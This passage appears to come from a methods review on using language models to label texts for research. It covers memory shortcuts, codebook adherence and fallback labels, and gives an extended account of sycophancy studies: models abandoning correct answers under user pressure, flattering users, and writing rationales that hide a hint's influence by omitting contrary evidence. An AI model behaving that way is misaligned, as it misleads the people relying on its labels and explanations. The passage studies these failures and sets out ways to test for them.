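Gender was different because all three models sometimes inferred it from the name, whether famous or synthetic. When the text did not specify gender, Luna abstained 68% of the time, Claude 86% and Gemini 93%. Wang and Song count the remaining answers as unsupported. But a first name is part of the text, and some codebooks would accept it as evidence, so a codebook with a gender field should specify whether names count.

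### Threats, rewards and safeguards

Wang and Song then added one sentence to the prompt. One version threatened to remove annotators with low accuracy from the project, another offered the bonus described earlier for specific labels, and a third told the model to work as fast as it could. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often Luna supplied remembered facts for famous names than for synthetic ones.

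| Field | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

For occupation, the threat added 8.7 points and the reward 12.4. The reward favors guessing, so its effect fits the argument about incentives to guess. The threat's effect is more surprising because the threat stressed accuracy. Wang and Song suggest that the model took accuracy to mean truth about the world, for which its memory was an excellent source. A prompt that stresses accuracy should therefore define it as agreement with the text. Claude and Gemini stayed at or below 0.1 points under every version.

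Two safeguards completely removed Luna's memory shortcuts. One was a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. The other was masking, which replaces the name with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]". Both had side effects on gender labels, which Wang and Song measured on texts that clearly indicated the person's gender.

| GPT-5.6 Luna | No safeguard | Reminder | Masking |
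|---|---|---|---|
| Extra remembered occupations on silent texts | 17.0 points | 0 | 0 |
| Correct gender where the text indicates it | 85.9% | 77.7% | 100% |
| Abstention on gender in those texts | 8.0% | 11.2% | 0% |

The reminder made Luna too cautious, so it sometimes ignored a plain "she". Masking the names left the pronouns as the only evidence, and the model read them correctly. Masking seems better for most fields if the software finds every name. It doesn't suit projects that need the person's identity, and it can't hide someone who is identifiable from other details, such as "the author of the Harry Potter books".

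A project can also label each text with and without the name and look at the items where the two labels differ. For Luna, this flagged 12.5% of items, with almost no false alarms where the text supported the label. Using the label assigned without the name in those cases raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. The method doubles the number of model calls, but running it on a sample is enough to show whether names are influencing the labels.

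### How far one affected model of three generalises

The result is solid for Luna itself. Wang and Song explored the data on 300 of the public figures, fixed their predictions, and then tested those predictions on the other 695. The occupation gap was 18.6 points in the first group and 16.3 in the second.

The study covers only three models, each at a medium reasoning setting and with one answer per prompt, so it can't show how common the problem is among models in general. Claude and Gemini showed no cases in almost 1,000 names, which makes a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely for texts like these. But the texts were only a sentence or two long, while real documents are longer and messier, and the names belonged to some of the most famous people in the world. Wang and Song also counted a label as a shortcut only if it exactly matched Wikidata, so near misses such as a neighbouring age bracket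 didn't count.

The two clean models did not behave alike on every task. Elsewhere in the study, the models read short notes about job applicants and rated their suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, with no option to abstain. Some notes mentioned only hobbies, which gave no evidence of leadership ability. For these, Claude gave almost everyone a 5, Gemini averaged 1.08 and Luna averaged 4.70. A famous name raised Gemini's average by 0.28 points and Luna's by 0.22, although Luna's increase was not statistically reliable in the second group of names. Gemini had abstained perfectly on occupation, age and country, so a model that passes the test on one field can still fail on another, especially one without a "cannot determine" option.

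A project should test the exact model, settings and prompt it plans to use on texts that lack the information needed for the label, and repeat the test whenever the model, settings or prompt changes.

### Whether the model applies the codebook's definition

A label can rest on words in the text and still be wrong because the model used a different definition from the codebook's. *Codebook LLMs* points out that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person, while CAMEO, a widely used scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest category. "Hundreds gathered to cheer the governor" is therefore a protest under the first codebook but not the second. Researchers can test for this error by giving the model the same text with each definition in turn. If the label stays the same, the model is not applying at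 least one of the definitions.

Toxic language raises the same problem. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez of the California Institute of Technology give the example "you are awful at this", which may be toxic under the rules of an online game but is not hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. Their study, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), tested nine models on five sets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful content. On average, the models were right 80.3% of the time when given only the name of the task, and 82.0% when also given the correct definition. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning together corrected only 34.8% of the errors they made with the task name alone.

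The researchers then supplied definitions from the wrong dataset. A narrow definition of hate speech led the models to underuse the label by 12.1 percentage points, and a broad definition of gaming toxicity led them to overuse it by 13.1 points. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85 and 91%, so it did not reveal the mismatch. The definitions had some influence, but one of the wrong definitions gave slightly better accuracy than the right ones (82.6%), perhaps because it was closer to how the original human coders had labelled the comments.

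Casanova and colleagues also suggest a simple check before labelling begins. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how similar the answer was to the dataset's definition. Models with more similar answers tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for differences between datasets. The correlation is strong enough to help choose between two models, but too weak for the check to replace a gold sample.

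Other tests change the codebook in ways that no model could have learned in training. In one test from *Codebook LLMs*, the tester adds a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence supporting elephants to the document. The model should drop the label only when both additions are present, so the tester runs all four combinations of original and altered codebook and document. Two small open models did poorly on this test with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan. They also did worse when the tester replaced the category names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", which suggests that they had been relying on the names.

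A harsher test swaps the label names, so that the definition of a riot might appear under the name "assassination". A model that follows the codebook should then label a riot "assassination". Scores were low in a test of this kind by He and colleagues, but the instructions and examples in their prompts still contained some of the original names. This contradiction may partly explain the low scores, so a tester should change the names everywhere.

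*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) ran the swap on three political datasets, with 1,000 documents from each and ten rearrangements of the names. The results below are for Mistral-7B, a small open model. The last column shows how often a random choice among the labels would match the supplied definition.

| Dataset | Kept the name's usual meaning | Followed the supplied definition | Random choice |
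|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, 8 labels | 55.8% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, 12 labels | 20.9% | 12.9% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos, 49 labels | 30.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the supplied definitions about as often as expected by chance, and most of its other answers matched neither meaning. Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times larger, did better on a smaller sample. It followed the definition 24.5% of the time on protests and on violence, but never on the manifestos, and it kept the usual meaning more often on all three.

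Definitions can still help despite these results. In the study by He and colleagues, models averaged 0.633 on 15-way event coding with detailed rules and 0.457 with category names alone. The swap test is also unusually severe, because a sensible reader who found the definition of a riot under "assassination" might assume a printing error. Real codebooks usually make small adjustments to what a familiar concept covers, and Casanova and colleagues found that models do respond to such adjustments. Neutral names and small changes to a definition are therefore fairer tests for most projects. None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026, so their results are a reason to run the test but don't predict its outcome.

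In the swap experiments, further training on human-labelled examples made Mistral-7B and another small model more accurate, but it also increased their reliance on the labels' usual meanings by 5 to 29 points and barely improved their use of the supplied definitions. A model trained on last year's labels may therefore keep applying last year's codebook. Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. When Mishra and colleagues supplied swapped definitions alongside examples with the old labels, Mistral scored 0.221 on the protest data. Relabelling the examples to match the definitions raised the score to 0.567, so it helps to revise the examples whenever a definition changes.

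### Retreat into "other", "neutral" and "no"

Efforts to stop a model from adding content can make it miss content that is present. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok label more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali, from six social media platforms. The labels for each comment were a topic, a sentiment, and a yes or no for hateful content and for sarcasm. Under the guidelines, annotators were to choose "other", "neutral" and "no" when unsure.

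Of the 500 comments that both people and the models labelled, people marked 46 (9.2%) as hateful. ChatGPT marked 9, Grok 10, Gemini 11 and Claude 26, an average of 14 (2.8%). The paper's overview gives 1.85% for the models, which seems to count only the hateful labels that matched the human ones. On average, the models missed about 80% of the comments that people considered hateful and 75% of those that people considered sarcastic. Gemini labelled 2 comments as sarcastic, compared with 35 for people.

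Pramanik and colleagues attribute this to the instructions. That is plausible, but they did not run a comparison without the default rule. The human annotators had the same rule but used the default labels less. The models' prompt also included an instruction to prioritise neutral labelling where appropriate, and the models received a whole spreadsheet of comments instead of one comment at a time. Difficulty with informal Bengali could also have contributed. A project can separate these causes by having the models label the same comments one at a time, with and without the default rule.

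The default rule hides uncertainty, because "No" in the finished dataset may mean that the comment is harmless or that the model couldn't tell. With a separate "cannot determine" label, a researcher could count the unclear cases and send them to a person. The test items should also include plenty of texts with clear evidence. A model that always abstains is right on every text that lacks the evidence, so the tester needs to measure both how often the model gives those texts an unsupported label and how often it abstains on clear ones.

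Sometimes the codebook causes a model to overuse the fallback category. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits, in which a statement may claim credit, share credit, shift blame or merely describe. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 70 statements "descriptive", but 29 of them had a different human label. Two of the codebook's rules conflicted. One classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as "descriptive", and the other allowed statements about the future to count as giving credit. Tai and Li clarified that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. On new statements, the score for "credit-sharing" rose from 0.589 to 0.653, while the score for "descriptive" fell from 0.623 to 0.605.

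A model can also use the fallback label too rarely. With the codebook on violence in Pakistan, the model found only 42% of the events that belonged under "other". It labelled 30% of those events "assassination", because the codebook applied that label to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li added the condition that the killer must have singled out the victim, and spelled out when "other" applies. The score for "other" on new reports rose from 0.429 to 0.535.

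Tai and Li look for such faults by reading five to ten documents for each common confusion and asking which label the written rule supports. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made the error. If it supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different human labels, the gold sample needs checking. If the rule is vague or contradicts itself, the codebook needs rewording, unless the new wording would settle a question about the concept that the codebook's authors never decided. A reworded rule may not help every model. One clarification written for Google's Gemma 4 raised that model's "credit-sharing" score by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, so the final check has to use the model that will label the data.

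## How deference to the user or the prompt gets into a label

A model can also mislabel a text because the prompt contains something besides the text and the codebook, such as a colleague's guess or a remark about the result the researchers hope for. Research on sycophancy explains why models respond to such cues, although most of it studies conversations and quiz questions rather than labelling.

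### What researchers count as sycophancy

Early experiments gave models questions with known answers and checked whether a user's opinion changed the reply. Perez and colleagues (2023) measured how often models agreed with users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues, whose paper first appeared the same year, asked models "Are you sure?" and found that they often gave up correct answers. They distinguished three behaviours: changing an answer to suit the user's belief, changing feedback to suit the user's preference, and repeating the user's mistakes. Malmqvist reviewed the research in 2024. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites that review to support a broad definition of sycophancy that covers both excessive agreement and flattery.

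Researchers have since proposed more definitions of sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, emphasis and omission. The table shows how many papers cover each kind, and some papers cover several.

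| | Position: factual claims | Position: opinions and interpretations | Person: abilities and character | Person: emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| **Subtle** | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

A model openly defers to a user's position when it changes its label to the one the user suggested. It could also defer subtly, by leaving evidence against the user's reading out of its rationale. Deference to the person matters mainly when users submit their own work for grading, because the model may flatter them by raising the score.

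Models rank differently depending on how a test defines sycophancy. SycEval, which measures how models respond when their factual answers are disputed, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers. ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation and similar behaviour in personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. A good result on a public test is therefore weak evidence about a model's labels unless the test measures whether the model changes its answers.

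Ye and colleagues also asked 106 researchers, including 47 who had written papers in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. They gave the highest rating to abandoning a correct position after pushback. They rated deference to a user's position about the same whether it was open (1.13 on average) or subtle (1.20). Deference to the person averaged 1.15 when open but only 0.14, close to neutral, when subtle.

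Individual experts disagreed a good deal. The reliability of one expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.960. Averaging accounts for the gap. If one rater has reliability *r*, the mean of *k* raters has reliability

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.184, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.40, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.69. A project that asks one colleague whether a rationale looks sycophantic, without a written rule, mostly gets that colleague's own idea of what the term means.

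### A written rule and how reliably people apply it

The three conditions from Li and colleagues described earlier (a cue, a shift towards it and a resulting loss of quality) are such a rule. In one of their examples, a user complains that an advisor is overreacting and that the introduction to a paper is clear enough for a top conference. A reply that calls the advisor too cautious and advises against much revision is sycophantic because it replaces a reasonable doubt with certainty. The reply would not be sycophantic if it mentioned the introduction's strengths but recommended another check.

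Three people applied the rule to 48 items from five domains. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.46 on whether there was a cue, 0.64 on the shift, 0.72 on the loss of quality and 0.67 on the final verdict. These are rough figures from a small pilot. Agreement was lowest on what looks like the easiest question, whether there was a cue, probably because the rule also counts implied cues, such as a leading question or an assumption presented as fact.

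Labelling makes the first two conditions easier to check, because testers can add and remove the cue themselves. The third condition still takes judgement, because some cues are evidence about the correct label.

### When it is reasonable to change a label

Ye and colleagues describe work by Atwell and colleagues (2025), who define sycophancy as how much further a model moves towards the user's position than a rational agent would after seeing the same evidence.

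With two possible labels, the comparison takes a few lines. Suppose the model gives "protest" a probability *p* of being right, and a colleague suggests "disapprove". The colleague picks the right label with probability *a*, whichever label that is, and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's. The case for "protest" now has weight *p*(1 − *a*), since the colleague would have to be wrong, and the case for "disapprove" has weight (1 − *p*)*a*. The model should switch if

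$$(1-p)\,a > p\,(1-a)$$

The term −*pa* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

$$a > p$$

The model should change its label only if the colleague is more likely to be right than the model was before the suggestion. If the model was 60% confident in "protest" and a colleague who is right 80% of the time suggests the other label, the probability of "protest" falls to 27% and the model should switch. If the model was 95% confident, the probability falls only to 83% and it should keep its label. A suggestion from someone who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence.

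The colleague and the model may both misread the same vague rule, which makes the suggestion weaker evidence than the formula implies. Even when it is reasonable for the model to follow the suggestion, doing so can spoil the data if the model's label is meant to check the colleague's. The two will agree more often, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the colleague was right. A project that wants independent labels should leave the suggestion out, however good the colleague is.

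### What training on human approval contributes

Most researchers attribute sycophancy mainly to preference training, the stage in which developers adjust a model according to people's ratings of its replies. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that this training is the primary cause, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies.

In a common version of this training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score *r* that predicts these choices:

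$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to write replies with high scores. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over an equally good but blunter one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the agreeable reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Even if no rater wants false agreement, a mild average preference for agreeable replies can produce it, because training favours agreement wherever the score bonus outweighs the penalty for being wrong.

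In April 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o praised any idea they had, even harmful ones. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had relied too much on users' momentary likes and dislikes, according to Губайловский's article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* in the Russian magazine TechInsider.

But the behaviour probably doesn't begin with preference training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tested 741 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from 30 open models. Each model read a short first-person story and a verdict on it, which the researchers had written as if the model had given it. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without giving an opinion, or made a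 neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Yielding is how much more often the verdict changed after an opposite opinion or a challenge than after a neutral remark.

Most of the models already yielded before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. OLMo-3 7B's yielding to an opposing opinion rose from 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining to 59 within 2,000 steps of the next stage, in which the developers added texts containing instructions. Apertus v1 8B yielded little (10 points) until its developers trained it on example instructions and answers, which raised the figure to 27. During post-training, yielding typically changed by about 11 points, up in some models and down in others.

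Post-training did more to determine *which* items a model yielded on. Huang and Cai predicted these items for the released Tülu-3 8B, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding its behaviour at the preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error. Using the behaviour of a model trained differently from the same base instead removed only 19%. A project that finds the texts one model yields on therefore can't assume that a closely related model will yield on the same ones.

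These results come from open models and from verdicts that the researchers planted. The pattern may differ when a model gives up its own answer. Huang and Cai cite another 2026 study in which models rarely abandoned their own correct answers under a bare challenge before post-training, but did so afterwards. Both accounts may be true. Pretraining may teach models to follow a stated opinion, and later training may make them back down when a user expresses doubt.

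### Reasoning before answering

Telling a model to reason step by step before it answers usually makes it less deferential. Feng and colleagues gave six models about 3,000 questions with right answers, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge, and about 3,000 without, such as everyday moral dilemmas. Some prompts added a hint from the user ("I think the answer might be ..."), and others attributed the hint to a Stanford professor. On questions with a right answer, the hint was always wrong.

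The table shows how often the hint led each model to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the hint.

| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, with reasoning | Professor's hint, direct answer | Professor's hint, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
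| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |

Reasoning made every model follow the hint less often except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed it more often. The professor's hint swayed every model but Llama more than the user's did. Models followed hints more often when their original answer was wrong and on questions without a right answer, which is a bad sign for labels that need interpretation. All six models are old, so the sizes of these effects may be different in newer models.

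Reasoning can also hide whatever deference remains. When reasoning pushed a model further towards the hinted answer, it often supported that answer with contradictions, calculation errors or invented facts. On questions without a right answer, it tended to ignore the considerations against the user's view. Yet reasoning written under a hint had much the same length, vocabulary, grammar and emotional tone as reasoning without one, so these features did not reveal the hint's influence. Even when a model moved away from the hinted answer, it rarely wrote that it was rejecting the hint.

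A rationale for a label can mislead a reviewer in the same way. If a user suggests the label "protest", the model may quote two real phrases that fit "protest" and leave out a third that fits "disapprove". Both quotations pass the search described earlier. The reviewer can find the omission by rereading the whole text, but needs a run without the suggestion to tell whether the suggestion caused it.

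### Cues in a labelling prompt

The table lists six cues that can appear in a labelling job, with invented prompts.

| Cue | Prompt | Following it is reasonable if | Following it is sycophancy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested label | "I think this is *protest*. Which label fits?" | The user is a reliable coder, or points to a rule or phrase that the model missed | The user's opinion alone outweighs clear evidence in the text |
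| Earlier annotator's score | "The first coder gave this essay 4 out of 5. Your score?" | The task is to settle a final score and the coder is known to be accurate | The task is to give an independent score |
| Researcher's hypothesis | "We expect opposition speeches to be more hostile. Rate this one." | It explains what "hostile" means in the codebook | The rating rises because the study needs hostile speeches |
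| Named source of the text | "From a Green Party leaflet: 'We need a new approach to energy.' Label the stance on nuclear power." | The codebook tells annotators to take the speaker into account | The name suggests the expected answer and the words don't support it |
| Challenge | "Are you sure?" | Rereading reveals a specific mistake | The model changes the label without finding one |
| Earlier turns | "Good, that's what we hoped to see. Next post." | Earlier messages corrected a misreading of the codebook | Praise or a run of similar labels affects the next one |

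The phrasing and position of a suggested label affect how often a model agrees with it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded differently to "I believe" and "They believe". Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, report that models agreed more with the first-person phrasing. They also cite a finding that models agreed more often when users gave their view in the original question than when they objected afterwards. A draft label in the prompt may therefore do more harm than a later objection.

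An earlier annotator's score can get into a prompt by accident, for example when the software sends the model a whole spreadsheet row. Judging by the professor's hint, calling that annotator an expert may make the model more likely to follow the score. The expert's score is evidence, but a model that always follows it provides no further information.

A hypothesis is harder to judge because it may be true. If opposition speeches are more hostile on average, a rational reader who is unsure about one speech would lean towards "hostile". But under the codebook, the label should depend on what that speech contains. If the model uses the hypothesis to decide unclear cases, the labels will appear to confirm it partly because the researcher expected more hostility from the opposition. It is safest to leave the hypothesis out of the prompt and put any definitions it contains into the codebook.

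Naming the source can lead to either kind of failure. The model may label the leaflet's stance "opposed" because it recalls the party's position (a memory shortcut) or because it treats the name as a hint about the answer the researcher wants. The label is unsupported in both cases, and masking the name removes both causes.

The question "Are you sure?" is evidence that a label is wrong only if people ask it more often after wrong labels than after right ones. The model has a reason to look again if a supervisor asks only after noticing a mistake, but not if a script asks after every label.

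A model that rarely changes its answer under one kind of pressure from the user may change it often under another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent commercial models on moral stories and compared their answers with and without each user message. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without the message, but a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points for the confident user and 21.7 for the mild challenge. Across the models, susceptibility to one kind of message was almost unrelated to susceptibility to the other.

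An opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its repeated answers had been most divided. Claude Opus 5 didn't move even on such borderline cases. Complex labelling produces many borderline items, so a model's average on easy ones may badly understate how much it defers.

A model may change its label after a challenge for reasons other than deference. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. When a model's first answer was one it seldom gives, it also tended to return to its usual answer, almost regardless of the user's message. Having the model write out a rationale before the challenge helped little, reducing the effect of an opposing opinion by 3.1 points when pooled over nine models.

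Earlier turns can matter even when they contain no instructions about the item. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of chats from 38 people, then had five models give personal advice with and without that background. A short user profile, like those stored by a chatbot's memory feature, increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after artificial conversations unrelated to the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with the users' chats or profiles.

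Repetition is a weaker influence, at least on plain facts. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user kept insisting on a false claim, such as that a square has five sides. Seven models affirmed the claim in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

None of these experiments on conversation history involved labelling, but it is easy to guard against a similar effect by giving the model each item in a new conversation, with the memory feature off and the same instructions every time. If a user corrects a misreading of the codebook halfway through, the correction belongs in those instructions, and the model should relabel the earlier items as well. Otherwise, items labelled before and after the correction will follow different rules.

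### How much deference remains in current models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

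Invented references are one problem that has become less common. In 2023, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. Newer models rarely invent references when given the same prompts, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the study, puts the rate for the leading models at or near zero. But labels can still contain unsupported content. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, filled in information from memory when the text didn't provide it.

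The results for sycophancy are mixed. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer held, including the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged, despite Губайловский's headline that models flatter more and more. Praise that follows the user's preference did grow stronger, and it is the behaviour closest to rating and grading. A prompt such as "I really like this essay. Score its argument from 1 to 5" states such a preference.

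Another November 2026 study seems to contradict the finding about challenges. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported that popular models quickly gave up established climate facts in tests by UNESCO and University College London. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reported that all 15 models in the experiment abandoned a significant share of their correct answers, most of them at the first objection. In Illingworth's similar test of 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only ChatGPT gave way, after Illingworth claimed to be a scientist.

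The two studies can both be right. Queen and Zou describe a trend across models, so individual models could still yield. The UNESCO report names only two of its 15 models and gives no separate results, so readers can't tell how the newest ones did. Its tests also used false claims of expertise and made-up evidence, as well as simple disagreement. The moral stories are closer to labelling than either study, because the model has to choose between two categories. Several recent models still changed their verdicts on those stories when a user disagreed.

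## Testing whether a label moves with a cue

Public sycophancy scores are a poor guide to how a model will behave with a particular codebook, so researchers have to run the model on their own items with and without a cue and compare the labels.

### Four runs for each item

The tester starts from a gold sample, because the test needs both wrong and right suggestions. For each item, they choose one wrong label in advance, preferably one that coders might confuse with the gold label. The model then labels the item four times, each in a new conversation. The table assumes an item whose gold label is "protest".

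| Run | Prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral 1 | Text and codebook only | Records the label the model gives without a cue |
| Neutral 2 | The same prompt again | Measures how often labels change without any cue |
| Wrong cue | The same prompt plus "I think this is *disapprove*" | Measures how often a cue pulls the label away from the text |
| Right cue | The same prompt plus "I think this is *protest*" | Measures whether the model also accepts good suggestions |

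The cue should resemble something the real prompts might contain, such as a colleague's draft label, an earlier score or the study's hypothesis. The wrong label it suggests has to differ from the label the model first gave under the neutral prompt, or the model can't switch to it. In a yes-or-no task, this excludes the items that the model already got wrong.

The flip rate is the share of items whose label changes when the cue is added. Some of those labels would have changed without the cue, so the tester subtracts the share that changed between the two neutral runs. In an invented example with 200 items, 10 labels (5%) change between the neutral runs and 34 (17%) change under the wrong cue. The difference of 12 percentage points, or 24 labels, is attributable to the cue.

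That estimate has a margin of error, which depends on how far the two groups of changed items overlap. If *b* items change only under the cue and *c* items change only in the neutral rerun, the standard error for *n* items is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If all ten unstable items also change under the cue, then *b* = 24 and *c* = 0, and the 95% margin is about 4.5 points either way. If none of them do, then *b* = 34 and *c* = 10, and the margin is 6.3 points. With the wider margin, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 18 points. With only 50 items, the margin would double, and a 12-point effect might not be distinguishable from chance.

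Many projects set the model's randomness to zero, which makes the two neutral runs almost identical. The subtraction then removes very little, even though almost any change of wording can alter some labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that labels on interpretive tasks varied even between prompts with the same meaning. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that seemingly minor choices, such as the phrasing of the prompt and the model, shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A fifth run can replace the cue with a harmless sentence of similar length, such as "This item comes from the second batch", to show which labels change even without a suggestion.

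### What one flip rate conceals

A low flip rate can mean that a model weighs suggestions well or that it ignores them all. To distinguish these cases, Nee, Zhong and Ni (*Wavering Oracles*, 2026) gave ten models multiple-choice questions and then suggested an answer. They measured how often a model switched from a correct answer after a wrong suggestion (*F*) and how often it switched from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion (*U*). The difference, *U* − *F*, is the model's selectivity. The table shows five of the ten models, all either small or a few generations old.

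| Model | Left a correct answer (*F*) | Accepted a correction (*U*) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 points |

GPT-4o-mini has the lowest flip rate, but it also rejected about two thirds of the corrections. SmolLM3-3B repeated whatever the user suggested, so a test with only correct cues would have made it look perfect. A labelling project can accidentally create the same problem if the prompt contains a human coder's draft label and the tester compares the model's label with that coder's, because a model that copies every draft scores 100%.

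Selectivity matters when the model's job is to review suggestions. For independent labels, any change under the right cue is a fault as well.

A model that passes with one cue can fail with another. GPT-4o-mini rarely followed a wrong suggestion, but Nee and colleagues also tried expressing doubt and citing an authority who disagreed. The model's first answer was correct 79.1% of the time, but it was correct at first and stayed correct under all three kinds of pressure only 29.8% of the time.

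Huang and Zhang's tests on moral stories and arithmetic show further problems with a single rate. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time when nobody had objected, and an uncorrected flip rate would count all of these changes as sycophancy.

The mix of easy and borderline items affects the result too. In ten models taken together, a fairly confident opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on borderline moral stories than on stories where a model had given the same answer 21 times out of 21. Claude Sonnet 5, which moved by 91.7 points on its most divided stories, moved by only 17.5 on the consistent ones. If a dataset contained only these two kinds of item, the overall effect would be

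$$0.95 \times 17.5 + 0.05 \times 91.7 \approx 21 \text{ points}$$

with 5% borderline items, and about 47 points with 40%. The model behaves identically in both cases, so it is better to report the flip rate for clear and borderline items separately.

Yes-or-no questions introduce another distortion. Huang and Zhang asked both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so a consistent model should answer "yes" to exactly one of the two. Under pressure, models often drifted towards "no" on both. In the largest case, the two "yes" rates together fell by 26.4 points. Researchers who ask only "Does this post contain a threat?" could mistake this drift for a change of judgement. Asking half the time whether the post is free of threats, and averaging the results, removes much of the distortion.

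When there is a right answer, the direction of the changes also matters, because a single flip rate combines useful changes with harmful ones. On arithmetic problems, a fairly confident objection made Claude Sonnet 4.6 give up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than correct ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

### Earlier scores and labels in the prompt

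Direct evidence from rating and labelling comes from Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models rate 20 texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the threshold for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Each model rated every text under three conditions:

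- The prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring rules.
- The prompt added that the text was a revision.
- The prompt added a full template, with the revision note, an attempt number and an earlier score.

The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Across more than 185,000 valid ratings, the full template lowered the average rating from seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Even modest shifts can move ratings across an acceptance threshold, and the share of texts that Claude accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

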